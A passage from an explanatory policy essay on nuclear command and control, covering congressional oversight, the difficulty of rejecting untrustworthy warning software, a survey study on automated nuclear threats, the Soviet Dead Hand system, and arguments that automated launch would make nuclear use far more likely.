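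These powers depend on Congress knowing what is happening. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Senate draft would continue a requirement for the government to report on the nuclear weapons enterprise every two years, while the House draft would require a report only every four. Under the House schedule, a planning tool updated monthly would go through 48 versions between reports.

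Cost and schedule make refusal even harder. Dumbacher and Stoutland accept that delay may be unrealistic when the old system has already outlived its design life. In that case, they would spend more on making the replacement trustworthy. In other cases, they would extend the schedule or relax the performance requirements. They also cite a RAND study of the Air Force's nuclear programmes, which described managers' fear of being "laughed out of the room" if they asked for certain resources. Managers who are afraid to ask for more testers are unlikely to recommend stopping a programme.

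Existing law also prohibits reducing the alert level of deployed ICBMs or cutting their number below 400, and the Senate draft would reinforce that prohibition. The United States therefore cannot respond to digital risks by taking these missiles off high alert, which some of the specialists interviewed for the NTI study suggested as a way to allow more time to check a warning. For example, an official who distrusts new warning software cannot lower the missiles' alert level while engineers repair it.

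A refusal is realistic only if the programme funds an alternative from the start. This might mean keeping the old software running for an extra two years, or designing the new system to work without its machine-learning component. The second option is usually cheaper if engineers plan for it early. If they leave it until the final tests, the programme may have to choose between using a tool that failed and having no tool.

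### Why automated threats might look effective

Most of these safeguards assume that a government wants people to control its nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, give a reason it might not. They surveyed members of the British parliament and the public about an imagined crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, with nuclear attack if they come to Estonia's aid. When Russia automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

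Nuclear threats are usually hard to believe, the argument goes, because leaders can reconsider when the moment comes. Carrying out a threat against a nuclear-armed opponent would invite their own country's destruction and break a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. If leaders have irrevocably handed the launch to a machine, their opponent can no longer count on a change of mind.

The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is a partial precedent for the system in the survey. It monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, and a person still made the final decision. The system in the survey goes further because its owner would use automation to win a confrontation that the owner had started.

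Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous and present their result as a warning. The result is also limited evidence about real crises, because respondents had to accept that the automation existed, while a real government would have to convince its opponent that the system was on and that nobody could turn it off. This would be difficult because software is easy to change and hard to display, and showing how it worked could help an enemy disable it. If the opponent suspected a hidden off switch, the threat would be little more effective than an ordinary one.

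The machine would also have to detect when someone had crossed the line. "NATO intervention" could mean an armoured division or a shipment of ammunition, and a third country could plant a false report of either. The machine would have the same problems as early-warning systems, but with no officer like Petrov to doubt the result.

Even a system that worked perfectly could make war far more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opponents defy an ordinary nuclear threat 80 percent of the time and that leaders then carry it out 1 percent of the time. The chance of nuclear use is 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.8 percent. If automating the threat halves defiance to 40 percent, but the machine carries out the threat 90 percent of the time when defied, the chance rises to 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percent, which is 45 times as high. To be no more dangerous than the ordinary threat, the automated one would have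 to reduce defiance to about 0.9 percent.

Some American writers want a dead hand for a different purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs one to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. They worry that a surprise strike could kill the president before an order went out. But the United States already has submarines that should survive such a strike, a line of succession to the presidency, and airborne command posts that can transmit a successor's order. Strengthening these would address the same worry without creating the risk that a false warning triggers a launch.
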